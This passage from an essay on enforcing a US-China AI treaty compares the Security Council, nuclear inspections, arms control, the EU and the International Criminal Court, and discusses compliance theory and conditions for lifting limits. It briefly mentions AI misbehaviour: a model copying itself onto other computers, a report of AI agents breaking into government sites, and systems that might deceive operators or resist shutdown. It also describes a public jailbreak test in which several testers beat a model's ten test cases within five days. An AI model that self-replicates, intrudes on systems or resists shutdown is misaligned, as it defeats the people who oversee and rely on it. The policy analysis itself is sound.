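The UN Security Council can act forcefully when none of its five permanent members objects. In 1990 it authorised a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, with the Soviet Union voting in favour and China abstaining. Western governments were still punishing China at the time for the killings around Tiananmen Square, so the five hardly shared a view of justice. They did share a prohibition on one state annexing another, as well as an interest in preventing it.

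The UN Security Council has never imposed sanctions on any of its five permanent members. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting rebels there. The United States vetoed a Council resolution calling on it to comply. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. Both countries had accepted the same rule against using force, but their vetoes allowed them to stop the Council from applying it to them.

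The veto also helps to explain why all five have stayed. The League of Nations, which the UN replaced, did not count the votes of the parties when it judged a dispute. In 1933 its members voted 42 to 1 to condemn Japan's conquest of Manchuria, with only Japan opposed. Japan left the League but kept Manchuria, since the other members were unwilling to fight a great power over it. Germany and Italy left within the next few years.

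### Inspectors without an army

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five states to have nuclear weapons and requires its other members to do without them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that those members don't divert nuclear material to weapons, but it has no power to punish them. If its 35-member board finds that a state has broken its obligations, the board reports the state to the Security Council.

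Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including monarchies, democracies, communist states and theocracies. Most have complied, though many never wanted a bomb. Some that did want one gave in to pressure from a protector. Chayes and Chayes (1993) report in *On Compliance* that American pressure in the 1970s ended programmes in South Korea and Taiwan that could have produced plutonium.

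Inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss a great deal, as they did in Iraq. In the 1980s they regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while it ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same research centre. Inspectors uncovered and dismantled the programme only after Iraq had lost the war over Kuwait, when the Security Council gave them far wider powers. In early 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The United States, the agency's strongest member, preferred its own judgement and invaded with its allies. They found no revived programme, which confirmed that the inspectors were right.

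North Korea tested whether a member could use its right to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. It refused them access to two suspected sites, then froze its plutonium production for some years under a deal with Washington. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. From then until 2017, the Security Council unanimously imposed increasingly heavy sanctions. The United States, Russia and China could agree to punish a weak state because none of them wanted it to have the bomb. But the sanctions didn't stop the programme, and the three powers no longer agree. Russia and China vetoed new sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 Russia ended the work of the experts who monitored the old ones.

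Iran's case is still unfolding. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators designed the agreement so that a veto couldn't block the return of UN sanctions. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found Iran to be complying, and Iran later exceeded the limits.

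Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. Iran denies that the old sanctions resolutions are back in force. In a note published by Mehr News Agency in September 2026, its mission in Vienna argued that their return had no legal basis and that some permanent members of the Council also rejected it. The procedure removed the veto, but Council members then disagreed about whether the Europeans had used it lawfully. Hobbes would have expected this, since no higher authority could settle the question.

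In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined soon afterwards. The board postponed its report to the Security Council three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). It voted for the report in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and concrete action is unlikely because both have a veto in the Council, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

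Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that attacks hit nuclear facilities again during a second war, which began in February 2026. By mid-November inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant, for a single visit. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran refuses further inspections until the United States lifts its military threat. Before the first attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA can no longer verify how much remains or where it is.

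The bombing did more damage to Iran's enrichment plants than any UN resolution, but it also left inspectors knowing far less about the uranium. Anyone planning a "Protective Action" under an AI treaty would face the same trade-off. A strike on the warehouse in Nevada might destroy 50,000 chips but also lead Washington to expel every Chinese inspector in the country.

### A prohibition that almost everyone shares

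Governments agree much more widely that chemical weapons are wrong. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans them for all its members, including the great powers. By 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, including the huge American and Russian ones.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, has a stronger formal procedure than the US-China council would. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. No member has ever demanded one. A state that made an accusation and found nothing might lose credibility and face a similar demand in return. Members of an AI treaty could therefore be unwilling to request inspections even if the treaty removed the veto over them.

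Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb. The United States and Russia had opposed interests in Syria's civil war, but they agreed on a plan and coerced the weaker state into handing over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Most of Syria's known arsenal was gone within a year.

But Syria had kept some of its weapons. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN investigation blamed Syria's government. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the investigation. In 2018 the convention's members voted, over Russian objections, to let their organisation name the perpetrators of such attacks. After the organisation blamed the Syrian air force for other attacks, the members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The suspension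 didn't make Syria disclose its remaining weapons. Inspectors got real cooperation only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

The shared prohibition gave members a reason to keep investigating after the Security Council had stopped, and it may have made states less willing to defend Syria openly. But it didn't restrain a government that was fighting for survival and had a powerful protector. Arland would be in a similar position if it were a close American ally.

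### Two rivals with no enforcer

Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear arsenals for more than fifty years without a common enforcer, although they were at least as hostile to each other as the United States and China are today.

Arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union survived at least one serious violation. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences and required early-warning radars to be near a country's borders and face outward. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres inside its border. Chayes and Chayes describe how the United States raised the matter for years and made progress on other agreements depend on resolving it, but kept the treaty in force. This was a form of coercion, since the Soviet Union wanted those other agreements. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed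 to remove the radar.

The United States could safely wait because one radar made little difference to the balance between countries with thousands of warheads each. Parties to an AI treaty would not have time to wait if breakout were fast.

These treaties ended one by one. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build defences against countries such as North Korea. In 2019 it left a treaty on medium-range missiles after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned. The last treaty, New START, expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026).

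Inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and in 2023 Russia halted the exchange of data. But according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, the United States never accused Russia of exceeding the limits. American intelligence could still watch Russian missiles without inspectors, but algorithms would be much harder to monitor that way.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, and the United States never officially replied. An American official called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate" (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). Analysts expect China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030, compared with roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. China refuses to negotiate limits while its arsenal is so much smaller.

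At their Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that they set no deadline and did not commit to a new treaty. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions.

Rawls predicted that a treaty between rivals would fail once the balance of power changed, and New START fits his prediction fairly well, although the change came from a third country rather than from either party. But these agreements also lasted through enormous changes, including the collapse of the Soviet Union. An AI treaty that did as well would outlast many presidents. It would need a way to admit new powers before its existing members decided it no longer suited them.

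### Common law and common money

Of the bodies discussed here, the European Union (EU) has both the most shared values and the most power over its members. To join, a country must be a democracy that respects the rule of law. The EU's Court of Justice can then overrule its government and impose fines, and national judges apply EU law in ordinary cases. The EU has no army to collect fines, but it distributes money that its members want.

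Poland tested these powers after its government set up a body that could discipline judges for their rulings. In 2021 the Court ordered Poland to suspend the body and, when it didn't, fined it 1 million euros a day. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. The Commission also held back much larger sums. The government made some concessions, but the sharpest change came after voters replaced it in 2023. Hungary defied a ruling on asylum seekers, and in 2024 the Court fined it 200 million euros plus 1 million a day. Hungary also refused to pay, and the Commission again deducted the money.

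These governments had promised to respect the same values and still disagreed with the Court about what those values required. Shared standards didn't guarantee compliance, even among democracies, but they may have helped keep the disputes peaceful. Poland stayed in the EU, most of its people wanted to remain, and opponents of the government could appeal to European law in their own courts and elections. A treaty between the United States and China would have no such common public. The treaty body also couldn't deduct fines from payments, because neither government would depend on its money.

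Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models directly, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing a systemic risk. The EU still allows companies to build such models if they manage the risks, whereas the Institute's draft would ban training at a tenth of that level.

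By December 2026 the Commission had held this power for only four months, too short a time to judge it. The Commission's record under a similar law on large online platforms suggests that it will move slowly. It opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine under that law, 120 million euros, in December 2025. The American government condemned the fine and later that month barred a former European commissioner and four campaigners from entering the United States, accusing them of censorship. If the Commission fines an American AI developer, it may again end up in a dispute with Washington. It also can't stop a training run in California, though it can threaten the developer's access to European customers.

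### A court founded on common values

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. About 125 states have joined its founding treaty, which appeals to the conscience of humanity, but the United States, Russia and China have not. The court has no police, so it depends on states to arrest suspects.

Members of the International Criminal Court have often failed to arrest people it wants when doing so would harm their own interests. In 2015 South Africa let Sudan's president leave the country despite a warrant for his arrest, and in 2024 Mongolia received Vladimir Putin, whom the court wants over alleged war crimes in Ukraine. Burundi left the court in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019, both after it began examining alleged crimes in their countries. In 2025 Hungary gave notice that it would leave, and Burkina Faso, Mali and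 Niger announced that they were leaving too.

The Philippines also shows how much a state's cooperation depends on who governs it. In March 2025, six years after the country left the International Criminal Court, its police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to The Hague. His successor had quarrelled with Duterte's family and no longer had a reason to protect him.

In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce recommends studying the court as a model because it enforces international duties on people rather than states. The court takes a case only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it. Under an AI treaty with that rule, Arland's own regulator would have the first chance to punish the company that split its training run. Pearce concedes that states are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court. In Shenzhen, the leaders of the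 three powers that stayed out of the court pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. An analyst quoted by The Korea Times saw this as a sign that "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer."

The court's members share more declared values than the parties to New START did, but they have found it harder to make one another comply. This may be because their common values are shallow, or because the court can require a government to surrender its own leader, which is more than New START required.

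### Does compliance need coercion?

Political scientists and lawyers disagree about how to read such records. Chayes and Chayes, American specialists in international law and arms control, think states generally intend to keep their treaties. Governments negotiate terms that suit them and often revise their view of their interests as they negotiate. Officials then follow the rules by routine, because recalculating the benefits of compliance every day would take too much time. An official who wants to break a rule has to persuade colleagues who assume the government will follow it.

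Chayes and Chayes argue that most treaty breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or changes nobody could control. They consider sanctions expensive, hard to organise and often ineffective, so they think it is better to clarify the rules, help states comply and make their conduct visible. They compare treaty compliance to a motorway where drivers average ten miles an hour above the speed limit and the police leave them alone. In their view, a treaty also works as long as violations stay within bounds.

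They admit that nobody can verify their assumption of general compliance. It isn't clear, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for some neighbours' borders against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also wrote before the outcomes of some of their examples were known. In 1993 they could cite North Korea as a state that had submitted to inspection under pressure.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but think this proves little. They imagine a school official who cuts the orchestra's rehearsals by 75 percent and finds that it makes no more mistakes than a rival district's orchestra. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music. States may likewise comply with their treaties because they sign only those they find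 easy to keep.

They argue that what matters is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty makes cheating more tempting, so it needs a heavier punishment. In their model of a trade agreement, two periods of punishment are enough to protect a 5 percent tariff cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

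Arms control gives some support to Downs and colleagues' theory that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. The first Soviet-American agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, largely froze the number of land-based launchers at its existing level. Its successor would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. The START treaty of 1991 went deeper, cutting warheads by about 40 percent, yet it had no formal enforcement mechanism. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say how many weapons it would have kept without the treaty. That is a fair point, but it also makes their theory harder to refute.

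Dai takes their work to show that the expectation of punishment helped secure compliance with some Soviet-American agreements, even though those agreements had no enforcement clauses. In that sense, the agreements were self-enforcing.

Trade is a clearer example of enforcement growing along with depth. Under the old trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When governments agreed to open their markets further, they created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling stands unless every member rejects it. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have made the deeper bargain without this change. But the United States came to resent rulings against it and blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since 2019 the appeal body has been unable to hear cases. A country that loses can now stall a ruling by appealing it, because there are no judges to hear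 the appeal. The stronger enforcement that deeper treaties may need therefore also gives a great power more reason to disable it.

Outside punishment may also weaken the parties' own willingness to cooperate, a possibility Scott and Stephan explore in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*. Some studies of individuals making contracts suggest this effect, but governments that distrust each other as much as Washington and Beijing do may have little goodwill to lose. *Paths to Compliance* (2003), however, argues from the EU's experience that punishment and help with compliance work best together.

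The Institute's draft treaty would require very deep changes in behaviour. It would stop companies from training models that they already know how to build and expect to sell, and governments from pursuing what might be a decisive military advantage. Downs and colleagues are the better guide to a treaty like this. States have complied with treaties that required little change from them, but that is no reason to expect them to keep this one without a serious threat of punishment.

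Their argument assumes that cheating is tempting, however, and they concede that it loses its force if states rarely have much to gain by it. If two governments both feared superintelligence enough, they would need little more than reassurance and clear rules to comply, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Their advice is also sound for small breaches, such as a late report or a training run slightly over the limit, provided that the limit is well below the level at which models become dangerous.

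A treaty can also fail when compliance is high. Chayes and Chayes mention that the members of the whaling convention fully observed its quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if its compute threshold were outdated.

### Comparing the cases

| Body or agreement | Shared values | Power over members | Hardest test | Position in late 2026 |
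|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch's authority | Few | Ownership of dangerous plants; punishment without a veto | Getting Soviet consent | Never created |
| Security Council | A rule against aggression, little else | Sanctions and war, with five vetoes | Wars begun by permanent members | Survives, but can't act against the five |
| IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Mainly fear of nuclear war | Inspection and reports to the Council | Iraq, North Korea, Iran | Survives, with little access in Iran |
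| Chemical weapons body | Broad agreement on the prohibition | Inspection, public blame, loss of votes | Syria | Survives; declared stockpiles destroyed |
| Soviet-American and Russian-American arms treaties | Few | Each side's own response | Krasnoyarsk; China's growing arsenal | Last treaty expired in February |
| European Union | Many | Binding courts, fines, control of funds | Poland and Hungary | Survives; Britain left in 2020 |
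| International Criminal Court | Many, at least on paper | Warrants, but no police | Arresting leaders | Survives, with several departures |

Force worked best against weak or isolated states, whatever the enforcers thought of one another's values. None of these bodies has forced a great power to give up something it considered vital. The EU and the criminal court both claim a foundation of common values, but the EU did better, probably because it controls money and access to a market. The arms treaties restrained two great powers that shared few values, but only while both still wanted the treaties.

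Seven cases are too few to settle much, especially as they differ in many other ways. Values and interests are also hard to separate. EU members share a commitment to democracy, but they also share a market that would be expensive to leave, so the Polish dispute doesn't show how much each one mattered. Soviet leaders may have rejected Baruch's plan because they were communists, or because any state without the bomb would have distrusted a state that had it.

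The sample is also biased because states chose which bodies to create and join. Great powers have refused to join bodies that could coerce them, so there is no record of how such a body would have performed with them as members. Shared values may matter most in making states willing to accept a common judge. If so, comparing only the bodies that exist would understate how much shared values matter.

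## Which disagreements about values would enter the treaty itself?

Two governments can count the chips in a data centre without sharing an idea of justice, but even a treaty concerned only with safety would contain clauses that require its drafters to take a position on surveillance, privacy, fairness or acceptable risk. The United States and China have so far avoided such questions in their talks on AI, so those talks show how much progress they can make without answering them.

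### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, US Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. He kept US chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Later that week, Trump and Xi met in Washington, where they agreed to set up an incident channel and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

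On 10 November Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working.

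Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced their understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Trump said the same day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what they would contain or when they would apply.

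Neither result includes verification or enforcement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. It also notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting called for human control of AI but mentioned no limits on military systems. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026).

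Neither the United States nor China has offered to slow down. In September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead. Two months later Bessent said there was "no turning back" and that American laboratories' lead protected against foreign AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. At the summit, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

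Beijing uses more cooperative language. It talks about preventing risks but also about promoting AI's development, and it has not proposed a halt. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

### Can the two governments separate the dangers from their values?

Wagman thinks the treaty body can be stable without shared moral standards, as long as its members agree on a short list of catastrophes and warning signs. No ideology benefits from an engineered pandemic, and a Communist official and an American conservative can both recognise a warning sign such as a model copying itself onto other computers.

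There is also a case for keeping the talks as modest as they are. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network by accident, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack, even if the two governments agreed about nothing else. Such an accident is plausible, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Asking for more could make the two countries lose the channel. But a channel works only if both sides answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon. Even a reliable channel would only help the two sides manage accidents, and would leave both free to build whatever they liked.

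Shared language can also hide disagreement about what the dangers are. In September Xi told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to the Chinese account quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). American officials had used the same word, "misuse", in earlier talks with China, meaning misuse by China among others. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says they were probably referring to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese side complained about American chip controls.

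"Human control" is similarly vague because it doesn't specify which humans. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi asked Trump to help ensure that AI "remains under human control". In China the Communist Party would expect to have the final say, while Americans disagree about whether the President, Congress or the companies should have it. Both governments can sincerely oppose AI that nobody controls and still want very different people to control it.

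### Which uses stay legal?

The Institute's draft treaty would let people keep using today's AI for what Scher and colleagues call safe applications. The drafters list mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression among the risks of more advanced AI. But a government can do a great deal of surveillance with existing models, and most face-recognition systems need far less training compute than 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require approval.

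The draft mostly leaves surveillance to national governments, which is a moral position, though a defensible one. The Chinese government would reject a treaty that also tried to end its camera surveillance of Chinese citizens, and if the treaty failed, those citizens might die along with everyone else.

The question also arises when a company needs international approval for a training run. A Chinese company might apply to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP to search private messages for signs of a planned protest. The draft requires the authorities of the coalition led by the United States and China to approve and monitor a run of this size, so American officials would share responsibility for the decision. If they may consider only whether a run brings superintelligence closer, they will probably have to approve it. Members of Congress could then accuse the administration of licensing repression.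 VOA lists human rights among the issues on which Congress could pressure the White House over its China policy.

If American officials may also object on moral grounds, Chinese officials can too when a company in California applies. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and have banned output that incites people to subvert state power. By that standard, an American model that helps people get round censorship is a clear case of misuse. If both governments raised moral objections, they might soon approve very little, so the narrow rule is probably the only workable one. That rule requires each government to tolerate its officials approving software that many of its own people find repugnant.

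### How much may inspectors see?

The draft also restricts research into better algorithms. It would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance, because such research may need only a few chips. Unlike counting cooling towers by satellite, looking for forbidden ideas requires inspectors to find out what people think, by questioning them and perhaps reading their notes and messages.

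American objections would start from the rights of individuals and companies. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it required inspectors to get a warrant if an owner refused them entry, and it allowed the President to block an inspection that might threaten national security. A ban on publishing algorithms would also raise free speech issues. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

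China's government already claims wide access to its citizens' communications, so privacy from the state would trouble it less, but it would object to giving foreigners that access. Until 1943, Britain and the United States had treaty rights that exempted their citizens in China from Chinese law, and Chinese schools teach this as part of a century of humiliation. An American company and a Chinese ministry might therefore both resist the same inspection, the company to protect private property and the ministry to protect sovereignty.

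Much of this is negotiable. For example, inspectors could examine records on a computer that never leaves the building, or question staff from an agreed list. Both sides have reasons to limit access because verification could leak sensitive information, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

### An engineer asks for asylum

The draft obliges the parties to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, a duty meant to make violations easier to detect. In the earlier example of a secret project with 200 engineers, the chance of exposure was 87 percent. If fear of prison made each engineer a tenth as likely to report the project, that chance would fall to 18 percent.

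An engineer in Hangzhou learns that her laboratory is training a model far above the limit. She tells an American inspector, then takes her children to the American consulate in Shanghai and asks for asylum.

American officials would probably see a brave woman who had held her country to its promises. American law already protects and rewards some informants, and granting her asylum would fit the United States' image of itself as a refuge. Her evidence would also be useful to American intelligence.

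Beijing would see a citizen who had given state secrets to foreigners, a serious crime under Chinese law. Granting asylum normally implies that the person would face persecution at home, so it would insult the Chinese government as well as take away its witness. When the activist Chen Guangcheng fled to the American embassy in Beijing in 2012, China demanded that the United States apologize for sheltering him. Chinese officials might suspect that an asylum clause in the treaty was really meant to help the CIA recruit engineers.

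If the countries were reversed, an engineer in Nevada might tell the Chinese embassy that the warehouse in the desert contains 50,000 chips. American law makes it a crime to pass defence secrets to a foreign government, whatever the motive. In 2013 the United States charged Edward Snowden with espionage after he revealed secret surveillance programmes, and President Obama cancelled a summit with Putin after Russia gave Snowden asylum. Washington would want the engineer to go to an inspector general or to Congress, while Beijing would be glad to call him a hero. Each government would welcome the clause when it applied to the other country's engineers, so the disagreement isn't simply between freedom and secrecy.

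The clause could also work unequally. If American engineers felt fairly safe and Chinese engineers didn't, a secret American project might face the 87 percent risk of exposure and a Chinese one the 18 percent risk. American negotiators would call this unfair, and a promise of asylum in America is one of the few remedies they could offer. Chinese negotiators could answer that they had agreed to limit AI training, not to change their political system.

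A more neutral clause might avoid the word "asylum". The treaty could treat a report to its technical body as fulfilling a legal duty, and let the informant's family move to an agreed third country without any finding that they faced persecution. The UN Security Council set a precedent in 2002, when it allowed weapons inspectors to take Iraqi scientists and their families abroad for interviews. But Iraq had lost a war and couldn't refuse, whereas two great powers would have to exempt such reports from their secrecy laws voluntarily.

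Someone would also have to decide whether the informant was telling the truth. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, codenamed Curveball, claimed to have worked on mobile biological weapons laboratories. The American government used his story in its case for invading Iraq in 2003, and he later admitted making it up. A treaty that offers a new life abroad to people with evidence of a violation will attract some people who invent that evidence. If each side judges informants for itself, the parties return to what Hobbes called private judgement, on a question that might lead to a military strike.

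### Who gets the benefits?

Xi has said that AI should be a "public good for the international community" and benefit people in all countries, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* (2025). Trump talks about AI mainly as an American lead to protect. In November 2026 he said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and wanted China to get only older chips. Each leader's position also suits his country's interests, since a country that is behind gains from sharing and one that is ahead has more to lose.

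A limit on training would make this difference a problem for the drafters. American companies have already trained many models above 10²⁴ FLOP. If they could keep selling those models while nobody else could train one as large, the treaty would preserve their head start, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Governments in Africa and South Asia could reasonably ask why their hospitals should pay American firms for a technology the treaty stops them from developing. Scher and colleagues also mention losses on the other side, including the end of America's technological lead and the benefits that everyone would forgo.

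The parties can bargain over these losses without agreeing on what would be fair. The United States could offer cheap access to existing models, or China could accept closer inspection in return for more chips. Arland may still think the distribution is unjust, but it can sign if its hospitals get what they need.

### Who may build the next system, and to do what?

The drafters intend the ban to end one day, and the treaty would then have to settle who may resume development first. Scher and colleagues list creating a globally monitored AI project as one of the conditions for ending the restrictions. A joint project would remove the race between rival laboratories, but its engineers would have to choose what the system should do.

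Safety engineers might agree that an AI system shared by two governments should not deceive its operators or resist a command to shut down. They would then need to know whose commands count. If either government could shut the system down alone, each would have a veto over everything it did. If shutting it down required both, one government could keep it running against the other's wishes. The system would also need a way to respond when people asked whether Taiwan is a country or how to organise a strike. Its designers could make it refuse such questions, but that would favour a government that wants to prevent discussion of them.

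The two powers could postpone the worst of these disagreements by allowing only narrow systems at first, such as models that design drugs but can't do general research. That would work as long as narrow systems were useful enough to satisfy both. A superintelligent system with general abilities could shape economies and governments everywhere, so choosing its aims would be close to choosing how people should live, which is the question the two governments disagree about most.

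### Finke on when to relax the limits

The treaty also needs a rule for deciding when AI development may safely resume. Finke (2026) studies possible rules in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He imagines that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement that limits training compute, and that they raise the limit in stages. He assumes that the signatories can't switch off one another's data centres, so the main penalty for breaking the agreement is a damaged reputation.

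Finke examined the exit clauses of earlier weapons and environmental agreements and found none that set a test for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The clauses mainly cover states that want to leave early. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a state must give three months' notice and cite extraordinary events. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve months' notice, and a state at war stays bound until the war ends. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any party end the whole agreement with two years' notice, but not before it had run for about fourteen years. Japan used this clause to end the treaty.

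These treaties could work without a test of success because most members never expected to want biological weapons or a damaged ozone layer again. Members of an AI treaty would be giving up something many of them hope to have later.

Finke judges possible rules by four criteria. The most important is accuracy: a rule should lift the limits when the danger has really fallen, even though companies will spend heavily to satisfy it whether or not their systems are safe. The second is sovereignty, which requires leaving governments enough freedom to change their minds. The third is verifiability, or whether everyone can tell when the rule's conditions have been met. The last is precedent, or whether a similar rule has worked before. Finke assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, which is more than either government shows today. The table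 gives his ratings.

| When the limit would rise or end | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| After a fixed time | Low | High | Medium | High |
| When a state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| After a period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| When a global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
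| When safety and preparedness have improved enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed end date for the limits would be easy to verify, but reaching it wouldn't show that lifting them was safe, and companies could stockpile chips in the meantime. A period without incidents would be weak evidence of safety because the models in use under the limits would be less capable than those that followed. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. A global project could give one country too much influence, and if the rule for ending the limits required China to take part, China could keep them in place by staying out.

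Only a rule based on measured progress in safety gets a high rating for accuracy, and someone has to do the measuring. Finke considers a council of experts, which might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limits, and recommend lifting the limits if they no longer made enough difference.

Governments might reject the council's verdict for two reasons. They might weigh the dangers differently. The experts might think mostly about AI escaping control, for example, while a government worries more about mass unemployment. The signatories as a group might also be more cautious than the experts, or less. Finke expects governments to foresee this, regard the council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to sign.

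More specific tests would give the experts less discretion. A treaty could require that no tester be able to trick a powerful model into producing dangerous output. Finke describes one system that people tested for 3,000 hours without any one of them succeeding on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Whoever sets such a test has to decide how many hours without a failure are enough, and that depends on how much remaining risk they will accept.

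### What "safe enough" means

Deciding whether AI is safe enough requires an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Let B be the benefit of lifting the limits if all goes well, L the loss in a catastrophe and p the chance of one. On this simple view, lifting the limits is worthwhile if (1 − p)B is greater than pL, that is, if p is below B/(B + L).

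Suppose both governments accept the council's estimate that p, the probability of catastrophe, is 0.2 percent. One thinks a catastrophe would be 199 times as bad as success would be good, so it accepts any risk below 0.5 percent and votes to lift the limits. The other thinks a catastrophe would be 1,999 times as bad, so it accepts nothing above 0.05 percent and votes to keep the limits. More research on p won't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about p.

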